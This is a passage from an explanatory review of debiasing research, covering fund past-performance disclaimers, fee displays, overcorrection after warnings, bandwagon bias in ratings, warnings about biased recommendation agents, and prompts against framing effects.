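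### Understanding the disclaimer but misapplying it

Johnson and colleagues looked more closely at how people interpret the SEC's disclaimer. In their first study, 167 people recruited online imagined investing a $1,000 tax refund in one of two funds. Each person saw a chart of both funds' returns over the last 4, 7 or 11 quarters. One fund's returns rose steadily and the other's had no pattern, but both funds had the same average return. Half of the participants also saw the disclaimer.

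On a nine-point scale where 5 meant no preference, the average preference for the rising fund was 5.60 after 4 quarters, 6.13 after 7 and 7.04 after 11. The disclaimer made no significant difference to this preference or to how it grew with the number of quarters. Inattention doesn't seem to explain this, because 81% of those shown the disclaimer recognised it afterwards, compared with 7% of those not shown it.

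The participants agreed strongly that past performance does not guarantee future results, whether or not they had read this in the advertisement. They also tended to agree that past performance is "highly relevant" to future performance. When asked what the SEC's sentence means, they favoured the interpretation that past performance is "a helpful but uncertain indicator" and tended to reject the one that it is irrelevant.

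Johnson and colleagues conclude that people understand the disclaimer but misapply it. This seems a little hard on readers, since "helpful but uncertain" is a natural way to read it. Most of the fault lies with the wording.

The first study was too small to test whether the disclaimer reduces the effect of a long run. Preference for the rising fund was about 1.4 points higher after 11 quarters than after 4. With about 28 people in each group, the standard error of any change in that difference is about 1 point, so the experiment would probably not have detected the disclaimer's effect even if the disclaimer had removed the difference entirely. The larger experiment by Mercer and colleagues is better evidence that the required wording fails.

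The charts were also unlike those that real funds produce. If quarterly returns were independent random draws, 4 would come out in ascending order once in 24 tries, but 11 would do so only once in about 40 million. A participant who decided that something other than luck was at work was therefore reasoning rather well.

### A stronger disclaimer

In their later studies, Johnson and colleagues tested a stronger disclaimer, which cited scientific research as showing that "mutual funds cannot perform any better than luck" and stated that their past performance is therefore irrelevant. In the second study, 120 people saw an advertisement for one fund with this disclaimer, the SEC's existing one, or a longer version that the SEC had proposed, which added that future performance might be lower or higher. The stronger disclaimer made people less willing to buy. The SEC's longer version did not change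 their willingness, and neither did putting the disclaimer at the top rather than the bottom.

The participants also rated, from 1 to 9, how much they agreed with four interpretations of the wordings. The figures for the SEC combine the SEC's two versions.

| Interpretation | SEC wording | Strong wording |
|---|---|---|
| Past performance is helpful but uncertain | 7.20 | 6.11 |
| The advertisement does not legally bind the company | 6.53 | 6.69 |
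| Past performance is completely irrelevant | 5.27 | 6.93 |
| Fund performance is random | 4.74 | 6.58 |

The strong wording moved people towards the intended meaning. But on average they still agreed both that past performance is helpful and that it is completely irrelevant, so the message was less clear to them than its authors had hoped.

The next table shows how people responded to the advertised funds in three of the studies. All three differences between the wordings are statistically significant.

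| Study | Participants | What they rated | SEC wording | Strong wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 120 people online | Likelihood of buying (1 to 9) | 6.59 | 5.68 |
| 3 | 70 people online | Preference for the fund with the longer record (1 to 7, where 4 is neutral) | 4.89 | 4.23 |
| 4 | 86 university staff | Likelihood of buying (1 to 9) | 5.23 | 4.29 |

These results show that the strong disclaimer makes people more reluctant to buy, but not that it debiases them. Showing that would require comparing funds with longer and shorter records and finding that the disclaimer shrinks the difference in their appeal.

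Only Study 3 does this convincingly. Participants chose between a fund with an 8-quarter record and one with a 4-quarter record. They preferred the fund with the longer record under the SEC's wording and were roughly indifferent under the strong wording. But when the same people divided $1,000 between the two funds, they put $604 into the one with the longer record under the SEC's wording and $541 under the strong wording, a difference that was not statistically significant.

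Study 4 was useful because 91% of the staff were enrolled in a retirement plan and most had invested in funds or something similar. But the longer record did not make them significantly more willing to buy, so there was no return chasing for the disclaimer to reduce. A fifth study, with 200 people, also found no return chasing. It added a disclaimer saying that index funds outperform managed funds over the long term. (An index fund buys the shares in an index instead of trying to pick winners.) This disclaimer did no better than the SEC's, and the strong disclaimer again made people less willing to buy.

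A regulator would also have to consider whether the strong wording is true. "Cannot perform any better than luck" goes further than the evidence, because some differences between funds do last. The staff in Study 4 were not easily persuaded either. When asked how far they would believe an adviser who told them that past performance is irrelevant, they gave an average rating of 53 out of 100. Mercer and colleagues' wording, that good performance *generally* does not continue, is easier to defend.

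### Drawing attention to fees

Even investors who accept the strong disclaimer learn only what to ignore. They still need a way to choose a fund, and the obvious one is to compare fees. The simplest way to make fees more noticeable is to state them in dollars instead of percentages.

Choi, Laibson and Madrian (2006), in *Why Does the Law of One Price Fail?*, asked people to divide $10,000 between four funds that all tracked the S&P 500, and paid them according to how their portfolios performed. The funds held much the same shares, so there was little reason to pay more than the lowest fee, but the fund with the highest fee had the best past returns. Newall and Parker report that showing fees in dollars was the most effective remedy in the published version of this study, and that it cut the average fee among Harvard staff only from $456 to $432. The lowest possible fee was $310.

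Newall and Parker tried showing the cost over ten years instead, which makes a small percentage look much larger. It also makes funds with higher past returns look more expensive. A 2% annual fee on $1,000 costs about $435 over ten years if the fund returns 8% a year after fees, but about $822 if it returns 16%.

In one of their experiments, 501 investors chose between four funds with fees from 0.5% to 2%. The funds with higher fees had better past returns. When the most expensive fund had returned 16% a year, 68% of investors who saw fees as percentages chose it, compared with 38% of those who saw the ten-year cost. Even among those who saw the ten-year cost, only 11% chose the cheapest fund. A second experiment, with 503 people from the general population, gave similar results.

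They also tested disclaimers, using a similar choice of funds and 1,003 participants. The control group saw the SEC's sentence, and the other groups saw one of three alternatives:

- **Fees:** Fees are the most important single factor in a fund's performance. Newall and Parker shortened this from a disclaimer by Fisch and Wilkinson-Ryan, in *Why Do Retail Investors Make Costly Mistakes?* (2013).
- **Loss:** Investments may rise or fall, but fees are "a permanent loss of wealth". This was meant to exploit loss aversion.
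- **Social:** Some investors go by past returns, but "funds with low fees have the highest future results".

The loss disclaimer had no significant effect, but the other two did. The social disclaimer worked best, raising the share of participants who chose the cheapest fund from 12% to 21% and reducing the share who chose the most expensive one from 43% to 28%. It worked again when participants received no bonus for choosing well, and when the researchers weakened its wording by adding "on average".

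The label "social" may be misleading, because this disclaimer does more than mention other investors. It also contrasts past performance with fees and promises better results, which the fees disclaimer does not. Newall and Parker looked for a stronger effect among people who tend to compare themselves with others and found only a weak trend (p = .073), so the disclaimer's clear advice may matter more than its comparison with other investors.

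### Is choosing the expensive fund a mistake?

The choice between funds in Newall and Parker's study is harder than it looks. The most expensive fund had returned 8% a year after a 2% fee, and the cheapest 2% a year after a 0.5% fee. Before fees, the expensive fund had therefore beaten the cheapest by 7.5 percentage points a year, while its fee was only 1.5 points higher. The expensive fund would be the better choice if more than a fifth of that 7.5-point lead continued.

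Choosing the leading fund is a mistake because such leads seldom last, but many people don't know that. A disclaimer that supplies this fact is education rather than debiasing, because Soll and colleagues' definition of debiasing excludes providing new facts. The distinction matters in practice because people who merely lack a fact should choose better once they have it, whereas people with a stubborn bias may not. The SEC's disclaimer states a fact that nearly everyone already knows, which may be why it achieves so little.

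In these experiments, people who scored higher on a financial literacy test were slightly more likely to choose the most expensive fund. Newall and Parker had not expected this, although two earlier studies had found something similar.

### Learning from experience

Real investors make repeated choices and see the results, so they might learn to stop chasing returns without any help. Weiss-Cohen and colleagues tested this with 1,600 people in three preregistered experiments, for which they had published their analysis plan beforehand. Participants chose between a cheap fund and an expensive one 60 times, once for each simulated month. After each choice they saw both funds' returns, and they earned a bonus based on their own results.

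The return of fund *i* in month *t* was

return(*i*, *t*) = S&P 500 return(*t*) + random noise(*i*, *t*) − monthly fee(*i*)

The noise averaged zero, so the only lasting difference between the funds was the fee. In two experiments the funds tracked the index and charged 0.1% and 0.7% a year. In the third they were actively managed and charged 0.5% and 1.5%.

The expensive fund was designed to have a better record in the earlier experiments, but not here. The cheap fund did better in slightly more than half of the months, which may be why most people chose it most of the time even without a disclaimer. The table shows how often they did so.

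| Participants and funds | No disclaimer | SEC wording | Social disclaimer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced investors, index funds | 86.4% | 83.5% | Not tested |
| Experienced investors, active funds | 79.2% | 78.4% | 91.0% |
| Inexperienced people, index funds | 65.9% | 66.3% | 89.4% |

The SEC's wording did not significantly change how often people chose the cheap fund in any of the experiments. Each group had about 200 people who made 60 choices each, which makes this the most convincing evidence that the wording doesn't help. The wording even seems to have harmed experienced investors with low financial literacy, who chose the expensive fund more often when they saw it. Weiss-Cohen and colleagues suggest that these investors may have taken a high price as a sign of quality once they had been told not to rely on past returns.

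The social disclaimer helped both experienced and inexperienced people, but it helped those with higher financial literacy more. More literate people generally made better choices in these experiments, unlike in Newall and Parker's.

People learned very little from experience. Over the 60 rounds, the share choosing the cheap fund rose by about 5 to 10 percentage points. The researchers compared several models of how people chose. Staying with a fund that had just won and switching away from one that had just lost was the best fit for 46% of participants, and always picking the cheap fund was the best fit for 23%.

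The participants' failure to learn in the index-fund experiments is understandable. The fees differed by 0.05 percentage points a month, while random noise made the gap between the two funds' returns vary by nearly 3 points. With that much noise, an investor would need roughly a thousand years of monthly returns to detect the difference in fees reliably from performance alone. Otherwise, she needs someone to point it out, or she has to notice the fees on the screen and work out what they imply.

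### How much do these remedies save?

The experiments report their results in different ways, but most can be compared by the share of the avoidable fee that each remedy removed. The avoidable fee is the average fee people paid minus the lowest fee available. The last column of the table gives these shares, calculated from the published results.

| Remedy | Average fee without it | Average fee with it | Lowest available | Avoidable fee removed |
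|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annual fee in dollars (Choi and colleagues) | $456 | $432 | $310 | 16% |
| Ten-year fee in dollars, best fund returned 8% (Newall and Parker, investors) | 1.61% | 1.47% | 0.5% | 13% |
| Ten-year fee in dollars, best fund returned 16% (Newall and Parker, investors) | 1.77% | 1.49% | 0.5% | 22% |
| Social disclaimer (Newall and Parker) | 1.51% | 1.32% | 0.5% | 19% |
| Social disclaimer, active funds (Weiss-Cohen and colleagues) | 0.71% | 0.59% | 0.5% | 57% |
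| Social disclaimer, index funds (Weiss-Cohen and colleagues) | 0.30% | 0.16% | 0.1% | 69% |

The same disclaimer removed about a fifth of the avoidable fee in Newall and Parker's study and well over half in Weiss-Cohen and colleagues' study. The most likely reason is that only Newall and Parker's participants had to give up a fund with much better past performance to get the lowest fee. Real investors often face this harder choice, because companies advertise funds that have recently done well, so the smaller effect is probably the better guide to what a disclaimer would achieve in an advertisement.

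Weiss-Cohen and colleagues argue that the SEC's wording fails because it discredits one way of choosing without offering another. This explanation fits their own results but not all the others. Johnson and colleagues' strong disclaimer put people off without offering an alternative, and their index-fund disclaimer offered one but did no better than the SEC's.

The two sets of results may be compatible, because the participants had different tasks. Johnson and colleagues mostly asked people whether they would buy a single fund, and doubt is enough to make someone say no. Weiss-Cohen and colleagues had people choose between two funds, which requires a rule for comparing them. If the tasks explain the difference, an advertisement needs a blunt statement that good returns seldom continue, whereas an app or website that lists many funds needs to direct people to the fees.

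The advice that "Funds with low fees have the highest future results" was true in these experiments because the funds held similar investments, but it could mislead someone comparing a cheap bond fund with a more expensive share fund, which has different risks and a different expected return. Software could avoid this problem by showing the message only when a user compares funds of the same type.

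### Warnings against following the crowd

The social disclaimer presents other investors as examples not to follow. The more common problem is herding, where people copy others instead of using their own judgement.

Herding is harder to classify as a bias than return chasing. A young worker who has never thought about disability insurance learns something useful from seeing that most of her colleagues have bought it, because they may have researched it and their circumstances are probably similar to hers. Following them is a mistake if they are copying one another or if her needs are different, and she can't tell from a general warning whether either is true. A comparison of what the policy would cost and pay out in her own situation would be a better basis for her decision.

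### Do mandatory disclaimers do more harm than good?

The evidence on fund disclaimers is mixed, but some researchers reject mandatory disclaimers altogether. In *Evidence on the Effects of Mandatory Disclaimers in Advertising*, Green and Armstrong (2012) reviewed 18 experiments and concluded that the required messages increased confusion in all of them and were ineffective or harmful in the 15 that measured perceptions, attitudes or decisions.

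In one experiment, teenage boys were more likely to dive into the shallow end of a pool if they had seen a sign forbidding it. In another, warnings about violence made people more likely to choose a violent film. Green and Armstrong suggest that warnings can backfire because people resent being told what to do, and because an official message can reassure them that somebody else has checked the product.

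Green and Armstrong also ran their own experiment for a court case about a Florida rule. The rule required dentists who advertised a particular qualification in dental implants to add that the state dental board did not recognise the organisation that awarded it. They showed 317 people advertisements for a dentist with the qualification and a dentist without it. Of those who saw the disclaimer, 21% recommended the dentist without the qualification, compared with 13% of those who did not see it. With about 100 people in each group, a difference that large would arise by chance more than one time in ten.

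We have good reasons not to apply their conclusion to investors. None of the experiments they describe is about investing. Many tested corrections of false advertising or statements about which companies were connected, and we can learn little about a clear disclaimer on fund returns from how people responded to a confusing sentence about dental organisations. Some of the experiments were also tiny. One compared 15 men who saw a disclaimer with 9 who did not. Such studies shouldn't be counted as failures, because they can miss an effect even when disclaimers work.

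Green and Armstrong's own paper also contains evidence that warnings can help. In one experiment, a disclaimer about two drug companies with similar names reduced wrong answers from 58% to 46%. The paper also cites a meta-analysis of product warnings in which people complied with safety advice 15.7% more often on average when there was a warning, though a third of the comparisons showed no benefit or some harm. The fund experiments are consistent with a more moderate view, that a warning's effect depends heavily on its wording. Green and Armstrong have a stronger case when they ask regulators to test a disclaimer before requiring it, since a simple experiment could have shown that the SEC's sentence was weak.

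Palmiter and Taha, two of the researchers who tested that sentence, argue in *Mutual Fund Performance Advertising* (2012) that the SEC should at least require a stronger warning, and should seriously consider bringing back its former ban on advertising past returns. According to Dow Jones, Taha reasoned that if a good disclaimer gets people to disregard the data, there is little point in allowing the data to appear.

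A ban would remove the temptation from advertisements without relying on investors to read or believe anything. But investors can easily look up past returns elsewhere, and participants in Weiss-Cohen and colleagues' experiments chased returns without seeing any advertisements. Brokers and comparison sites would still have to decide how prominently to show past returns and whether to show fees as a small percentage or as the hundreds of dollars they add up to.

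## When a warning creates a new error

The SEC's disclaimer fails because it doesn't change what readers do. A more forceful warning can fail differently, by making people change judgements that were sound. Readers have to correct their own judgements after a warning, but they usually can't tell how large their error is, or whether they have made one.

### The steps of correction

Suppose a diner thinks a restaurant deserves 3 stars. A review site shows her an average of 4.5, which raises her rating to 4, and then displays a warning that other people's ratings may influence hers. To get back to 3, she must notice the warning, believe it applies to her, know in which direction and how far the average has moved her rating, and then adjust by that amount, and she can go wrong at any of these steps.

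| What goes wrong | Her rating | Result |
|---|---|---|
| She doesn't notice the warning | 4 | The bias remains |
| She thinks it applies only to other people | 4 | The bias remains |
| She gets the direction wrong | 5 | The bias doubles |
| She adjusts too little | 3.5 | Half the bias remains |
| She adjusts too much | 2 | An equally large error the other way |
| She would have given 3 anyway, but thinks the average swayed her | 2 | A new error |

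The last two rows both show overcorrection. They need different remedies because the first diner should adjust less and the second should not adjust at all.

Many people fail at the first step out of habit. Schaffhauser (2014), in *Research*, describes a Brigham Young University experiment in which computer users said they cared about security but routinely ignored warnings about it, partly because they had seen similar messages so often. The second step fails because people tend to miss their own biases. *Bias in bias recognition* reports this pattern even when researchers asked people to predict reactions in specific situations, rather than asking outright who was biased.

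Judging the size of a bias is hard even when its direction is obvious. *Overcorrection* describes a study in which participants rated two job candidates. Both had two positive letters of recommendation, but the second also had a negative one that later turned out to be irrelevant. Participants should have rated the candidates equally, but they preferred the second, apparently because they adjusted for the negative letter by more than it had lowered their opinion of him.

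In 1994, the psychologists Timothy Wilson and Nancy Brekke reviewed experiments that had alerted people to a possible bias. In a passage quoted in Econlib's *Overcoming Bias* (2010), they report that awareness eliminated the bias in some studies, but that people corrected too little in others and too much in still others.

### Correcting for a bias that is absent

Richard Petty and Duane Wegener proposed the flexible correction model to explain these mixed results. In this model, people correct for the bias they *think* they have. To do so, they need a theory of its direction and size, and that theory may be wrong.

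Petty, Wegener and White (1998), in *Flexible Correction Processes in Social Judgment*, tested this on 56 students at Ohio State University. The students read a speech with strong arguments for making final-year students pass a general exam. The speaker had worked at the University of Michigan, a rival, and had either praised or insulted Ohio State's students. Half of the participants read that the exam might start the following year, which gave them reason to read carefully. The others read that it was ten years away, and had to keep a seven-digit number in mind. Just before the students gave their opinions, the researchers told some of them not to let their feelings about the speaker influence their answers.

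Opinions could range from −16 to +16. Without the instruction, distracted students were 6.1 points more favourable to the exam when they liked the speaker. For careful readers the difference was only 0.6 points, so they had almost no bias to correct. Averaged across both groups, the instruction shifted the difference by 5.7 points, from 3.4 in favour of the likable speaker to 2.4 in favour of the dislikable one. The researchers found no sign that the shift depended on how carefully people had read. If the shift was the same for both groups, it almost exactly cancelled the distracted students' bias and gave the careful readers a new bias of about 5 points in favour of the dislikable speaker.

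These figures are rough because each group had only seven students. But in an earlier experiment in the same paper, with 120 students, the instruction also slightly reversed the speaker's influence. It did not make students any better at telling strong arguments from weak ones, which suggests that a warning may lead people to correct for a bias without thinking much harder about the subject.

An instruction to correct for bias can fail when people don't want to correct. Midway through the second experiment, Michigan's football team beat a previously undefeated Ohio State. Petty and colleagues analysed the later sessions separately and found that the instruction had no effect on those students, who reported making little effort to ignore their feelings about the speaker.

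### Ratings that follow the crowd

Bandwagon bias, the tendency to shift a rating towards the displayed average, seems to be common. The American Marketing Association's *What Drives Herding Behavior in Online Ratings* (2019) describes an analysis of about 2 million ratings by 44,108 board gamers, who followed both their friends and the wider crowd. On average, the crowd had more influence.

Wu, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *A Warning Approach to Mitigating Bandwagon Bias in Online Ratings*, used the flexible correction model to predict how a warning would affect raters, and tested the prediction in four experiments. A plain alert about the risk of bias reduced bandwagon bias in people whose initial assessment showed it, but distorted the ratings of people whose initial assessment did not. An alert combined with a ranking task reduced the bias without distorting the other ratings.

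The ranking task probably helps with the last steps of correction. A plain alert gives the diner a reason to move away from 4.5 but no way to judge how far. If she first has to rank the restaurant among others she knows, she can compare it with those instead of relying only on the displayed average, and she may find that her original rating was right. If this explanation is correct, ranking might work without any alert, which would be simpler.

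This design is more informative than most tests of warnings because it includes people who have no bias to correct. Cheng and Wu, for example, gave every shopper either a positive or a negative message, so they could not test how a warning affects someone who has read a neutral message.

Review sites face a further difficulty because some raters err in the opposite direction. Columbia Business School's *How Much Should We Trust Online Ratings* distinguishes people who herd from people who compensate by exaggerating their score to pull the average towards what they think the product deserves. Wu, Guo and Chen (2017), in *Mitigating the Dependence Bias in Online Ratings*, likewise treat movement towards and away from earlier ratings as two directions of the same problem. Someone who thinks a restaurant deserves 3 stars but gives it 1 to bring down a 4.5 average is already too far from the crowd,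 and an alert about following the crowd can only encourage her to exaggerate.

### Warnings about biased recommendations

Many online shops use product recommendation agents, software that suggests products based on a shopper's stated preferences or past behaviour. The shop usually controls the agent and may set it to favour products that the shop wants to sell. A shopper can err by trusting a biased agent or by distrusting an unbiased one.

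Signal detection theory, which researchers first applied to tasks such as spotting aircraft on radar, separates a person's ability to tell two things apart from her readiness to raise the alarm. A hit is a correct report that an agent is biased, and a false alarm is a report of bias in an honest agent. Her ability is

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

where z converts a percentage into a position on the normal curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. A person who merely grows more suspicious gets more hits and more false alarms, and her d′ stays the same. The numbers in this table are invented to illustrate the difference.

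| Condition | Hits | False alarms | d′ | Correct verdicts if 1 agent in 5 is biased |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No warning | 50% | 20% | 0.8 | 74% |
| Plain warning | 70% | 38% | 0.8 | 64% |
| Warning with useful advice | 70% | 10% | 1.8 | 86% |

With the plain warning, shoppers catch more biased agents but make more mistakes overall, because most agents are honest and shoppers wrongly suspect more of them. At these hit and false-alarm rates, the warning would reduce mistakes only if more than 47% of agents were biased.

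Bo Xiao and Izak Benbasat found the same pattern of gains and losses in an online experiment, reported in *Designing Warning Messages for Detecting Biased Online Product Recommendations* (2015). A plain warning increased both hits and false alarms. Adding advice on how to check for bias increased hits but reduced false alarms, so people got better at telling biased agents from unbiased ones. The advice worked best when its wording emphasised what shoppers stood to lose by ignoring it. This is goal framing, which usually has very small effects, so the advice is safer to copy than the wording.

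Xiao and Tan (2006), in *Reducing the Perceived Deception of Product Recommendation Agents*, suggest that such advice could tell shoppers to compare a recommended product's features with the preferences they gave, compare the recommended products with one another, or look for reviews elsewhere. But outside reviews won't expose an agent that recommends popular products to people with unusual needs, since those products will have good reviews.

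Advice to check a recommendation helps only if people follow it. According to UBC News' *Personalized online product recommendations may be more deceptive than they seem* (2018), a later study by Xiao and Benbasat found that biased recommendations based on a shopper's own search criteria led people to choose worse products with more confidence. Shoppers who did no further research were more likely to be misled, even if the site had warned them to check. People chose whether to check, so those who didn't may also have differed in other ways, such as how much they knew about the product.

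### Discounting useful evidence

Some biases come from giving too much weight to information that deserves a little. For instance, people tend to find a statement more believable when they have seen it before. *Looks familiar, appears more valid?* (Huang and Kuo, 2015) confirmed this in a study of 108 people over several sessions. On-screen warnings during the decision reduced the unjustified growth in confidence, and participants reconsidered and adjusted their decisions.

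Whether an investor should discount repeated information depends on where the repetition comes from. If three analysts separately conclude that a company is in trouble, she has more reason to worry than if one does, but three newspapers reprinting one analyst's opinion give her no more reason than the original. A warning to discount anything repeated would help her with the reprinted opinion but mislead her about the three separate ones.

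A more specific warning can avoid this. *Metacognitive Myopia in Hidden-Profile Tasks* describes an experiment in which 95 people evaluated several options after seeing some of the information repeatedly. The researchers warned roughly half of them that the repetitions came from speakers with vested interests. Repetition shifted the evaluations by 28 points without the warning and, going by the published averages, by about 9 with it. The same averages imply that the influence of independent information rose from 8 points to about 23. The warning therefore seems to have directed people to better evidence instead of making them doubt everything. It did so partly by telling them something new about the speakers, which goes beyond debiasing as Soll and colleagues define it.

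Septiari and Goedono's auditing experiment shows the drawback of a vaguer warning. Their warnings narrowed the framing gap by cutting reliance on the aid from 0.42 to about 0.20 among people who had read the positive description. Whether these people overcorrected depends on how much they should have relied on the aid. The researchers acknowledge that their measure can't distinguish reliance from overreliance.

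A rough calculation suggests that the warnings made estimates less accurate on average. If a participant first estimated 700,000 rupiah, the figure the case material pointed to, and the aid then recommended 750,000, average levels of reliance would move her to 721,000 without a warning and 710,000 with one. When the aid is right, she misses by 29,000 without a warning and 40,000 with one. The aid is wrong in 2 cases out of 10. Assuming her first estimate was exactly right in those cases, she misses by 21,000 without a warning and 10,000 with one. Weighted by how often the aid is right or wrong, the warning raises her average error by about a quarter, from 27,400 to 34,000.

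(The paper's appendix has the aid recommending 800,000 instead. That would double all of these errors but leave the comparison unchanged.)

On these assumptions, the positive description had led people towards a sensible level of trust, and the warning made the two groups agree by making one of them less accurate. The result would be different if the aid made huge errors when it was wrong.

### How many users must be biased?

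A designer who can't tell which users are biased has to decide whether to warn everyone. Suppose a share *p* of users is biased by an amount *b* and the rest are not biased at all. The warning removes a fraction *r* of the bias and adds an error *d* to everyone else. The average size of the error is then

- without the warning: *pb*
- with the warning: *p*(1 − *r*)*b* + (1 − *p*)*d*

The warning helps on average if the second quantity is smaller than the first. This requires *prb* > (1 − *p*)*d*, which rearranges to

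*p* > *d* / (*rb* + *d*)

For example, suppose bandwagon bias adds 1 star to a rating, and a warning halves this effect but makes unbiased raters mark products down by 0.2 stars. The break-even share of biased raters is 0.2 / (0.5 + 0.2), or about 29%. If 40% of raters are biased, the warning reduces the average error from 0.40 to 0.32 stars. If only 20% are biased, it increases the average error from 0.20 to 0.26 stars.

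A designer could lower the break-even share to 17% either by making the warning twice as effective or by halving its harm to unbiased users. Wu and colleagues' results suggest that a ranking task might reduce *d* to zero. If it does, the warning is worth showing however rare the bias is, ignoring the time it takes.

The warning becomes more attractive if one large error does more damage than several small ones. If damage grows with the square of the error, the break-even share in this example falls from 29% to about 5%.

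A warning could still help a site that uses only the average rating, because errors in opposite directions cancel. If 20% of raters are biased, the average is 0.20 stars too high without the warning and 0.06 stars too low with it. The warning makes the published average more accurate but the typical individual rating less accurate. This would suit a restaurant guide, but not software that uses each person's ratings to recommend products to them.

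Software can also make a warning more likely to help by showing it only to users who seem biased. Suppose 20% of users are biased, and a program flags 70% of them along with 20% of the unbiased users. About 47% of the flagged users are then biased, well above the 29% needed, so the warning does good if only they see it, even though it would do harm if everyone saw it. A brokerage could do this by warning customers about past returns only when they sort a list of funds by past returns.

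## Prompts that make people consider the other side

A prompt gives people a task to finish before they decide, such as writing down their reasons, while a warning tells them they may be biased and leaves them to work out what to do about it. The prompt doesn't have to mention bias, and people who think only others are biased can still do the task. They also don't have to guess how far bias has shifted their judgement.

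Three kinds of prompt might help against framing. The table shows how each might work on an investor who has just read that a fund failed to beat the market in three of the last ten years.

| Prompt | What the investor writes | Why it might weaken the frame |
|---|---|---|
| Elaboration | Her reasons for buying the fund or not | She looks past the word "failed" to the facts |
| Pros and cons | The fund's advantages and disadvantages | She has to find something good about a fund described by its failures |
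| Considering the opposite | The case against her first reaction, or the same facts in positive terms | She sees the description that she wasn't given |

### Explaining a choice

Cheng, Wu and Lin (2014), in *Reducing the influence of framing on internet consumers' decisions*, studied the role of elaboration in reducing framing effects on online shoppers. Elaboration may be a weak remedy, because people can think hard about a description without considering another way to describe the same facts. The investor might justify her reluctance by pointing to the three failures, which only repeats the frame in her own words. This would explain LeBoeuf and Shafir's finding that students who justified their choices were as susceptible as those who did not. Yang and Lin (2014), in *Effects of Attribute Framing Varying with the Elaboration in Online Shopping*, even found that high elaboration made shoppers'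 intentions to buy more susceptible to the frame.

Earlier results were mixed. LeBoeuf and Shafir describe a 1991 experiment by Paul Miller and Nancy Fagley in which the frame had a significant effect only on people who gave no reasons. But several well-known framing effects did not appear in that experiment even among people who weren't asked for reasons, so it was a poor test of whether giving reasons reduces framing effects. In one study by Takemura, the framing effect disappeared among people who justified their choices. In another, 54% of the people who justified their choices gambled under the gain description and 81% under the loss description, and that 27-point gap is about what researchers find without any remedy.

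The timing of the prompt may matter. LeBoeuf and Shafir asked students for a preference and a brief rationale together, so students could choose first and then find reasons. *Debiasing the Framing Effect in Younger and Older Adults' Medical Decision Making* (Woodhead, 2006) describes an experiment by Winston Sieck and Frank Yates in which writing about the disease problem before choosing weakened the framing effect, but expecting to write about it afterwards did not. Neither weakened the effect on a second problem, about a scholarship.

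### Listing advantages and disadvantages

Listing pros and cons makes it harder for people to think only in terms of the description they were given. A patient who reads that 90 of 100 people survive an operation and then lists its pros and cons has to write down a disadvantage, and the obvious one is that the other 10 die.

In *Framing effect debiasing in medical decision making* (2008), Almashat, Ayotte and colleagues gave 102 students three imaginary medical decisions. Some students listed the advantages and disadvantages of each treatment before choosing. The control group showed a framing effect in two of the three decisions, and the group that made lists showed no framing effect in those two.

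Woodhead tried a similar prompt on 63 students and 61 older adults with an average age of 77. They chose between surgery and radiation for lung cancer three times, with the figures given as running totals, as separate counts for each period and as life expectancy. Each person saw either survival or death figures throughout. Instead of the prompt, the control group answered questions about stress, dental hygiene and fitness, which took similar time and effort.

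The framing gap in the table is the percentage of people who chose surgery when shown survival figures minus the percentage who chose it when shown death figures. Because of rounding, some rows are off by one.

| Participants | Format | Gap, control | Gap, pros and cons | Debiasing effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students | Running totals | 38 | 22 | 15 |
| Students | Separate counts | 38 | 17 | 21 |
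| Students | Life expectancy | 6 | 18 | −11 |
| Older adults | Running totals | −1 | 45 | −45 |
| Older adults | Separate counts | 43 | 40 | 3 |
| Older adults | Life expectancy | 23 | 17 | 6 |

Woodhead concluded that the prompt worked for students, because both of their significant gaps stopped being significant, and that it failed for older adults. The groups were too small to support either conclusion. With about 15 people in each group, the standard error of each debiasing effect is roughly 24 points, so the students' improvements of 15 and 21 points could easily be chance, and so could the effect of −45 points among older adults.

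The same problem affects the more encouraging result from Almashat and colleagues. If they divided their 102 students evenly into four groups, the prompt would have had to reduce the framing effect by about 40 points to show clear debiasing in any one case. Students in both studies moved in the hoped-for direction where there was a clear bias to remove, so the prompt is promising but unproven.

Woodhead's observations suggest that listing can go wrong when people don't use the figures in front of them. Older participants often wrote about friends and relatives instead, and one comment was that radiation had been very painful for a neighbour. Such experiences may be sensible to consider, but recalling them doesn't help people convert survival figures into death figures. A form could ask for at least one advantage and one disadvantage taken from the numbers on the screen.

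### Doing the arithmetic

A different approach is to encourage people to calculate. *Reducing the framing effect in older and younger adults* (Thomas and Millar, 2011) used a series of imaginary bets. In one, people received $150 and chose between a sure gain of $270 and a 90% chance of gaining $300. In another, they received $450 and chose between a sure loss of $30 and a 10% chance of losing $300. Both problems offer the same choice between ending with $420 for certain and taking a gamble with a 90% chance of ending with $450 and a 10% chance of ending with $150. The gamble is also worth $420 on average.

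In the first experiment, 240 people stopped after every four choices to do a short task. Half solved multiplications such as 20% of $200, and the others recalled the amounts they had received at the start of each bet. In the second experiment, 272 people were told at the start either to "think like a scientist", using logic, or to think like a gambler and trust their gut feelings. The gaps below are in percentage points.

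| Experiment | Age group | Gap, comparison task or instruction | Gap, analytic task or instruction | Debiasing effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplying or recalling | Younger | 10 | 2 | 8 |
| Multiplying or recalling | Older | 30 | 3 | 27 |
| Scientist or gambler | Younger | 9 | 0 | 9 |
| Scientist or gambler | Older | 14 | −1 | 15 |

These experiments are better than the medical ones because they had more participants, each of whom made many choices. In the second experiment, the interaction between frame and instruction was significant, which is direct evidence that the two instructions had different effects.

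It is less clear that the analytic instruction caused the difference, because neither experiment had a group that chose without any task or instruction. Telling people to trust their gut may have increased the framing effect, and Thomas and Millar acknowledge that the memory task may have distracted older people from the figures.

A larger experiment shows that this kind of comparison can mislead. In *How to activate intuitive and reflective thinking in behavior research?*, Isler and Yilmaz (2022) gave 3,667 British adults five reasoning problems with tempting wrong answers. In one of them, a bat and a ball cost £1.10 together, and the bat costs £1 more than the ball. Many people answer that the ball costs 10 pence, but it costs 5. People told to rely on emotion scored 0.53 standard deviations below the control groups, while people told to rely on reason scored only 0.01 above them. Without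 control groups, the researchers would have seen a large difference between the two instructions and might have concluded that telling people to rely on reason improved their scores.

The multiplication task is harder to dismiss, because it has people practise the calculation that shows the sure option and the gamble are worth the same. But it worked on people who saw both gain and loss versions of the bets in one session, and LeBoeuf and Shafir's keen thinkers also did better in that situation. An investor reading a single advertisement sees only one version, which makes its framing harder to resist.

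### Considering the opposite

Considering the opposite deals with this difficulty directly, because the investor has to produce the second description herself. With the fund that failed to beat the market in three of the last ten years, she would take these steps before deciding:

1. Write down the count, the total and the standard of comparison: 3 years out of 10, measured against the market.
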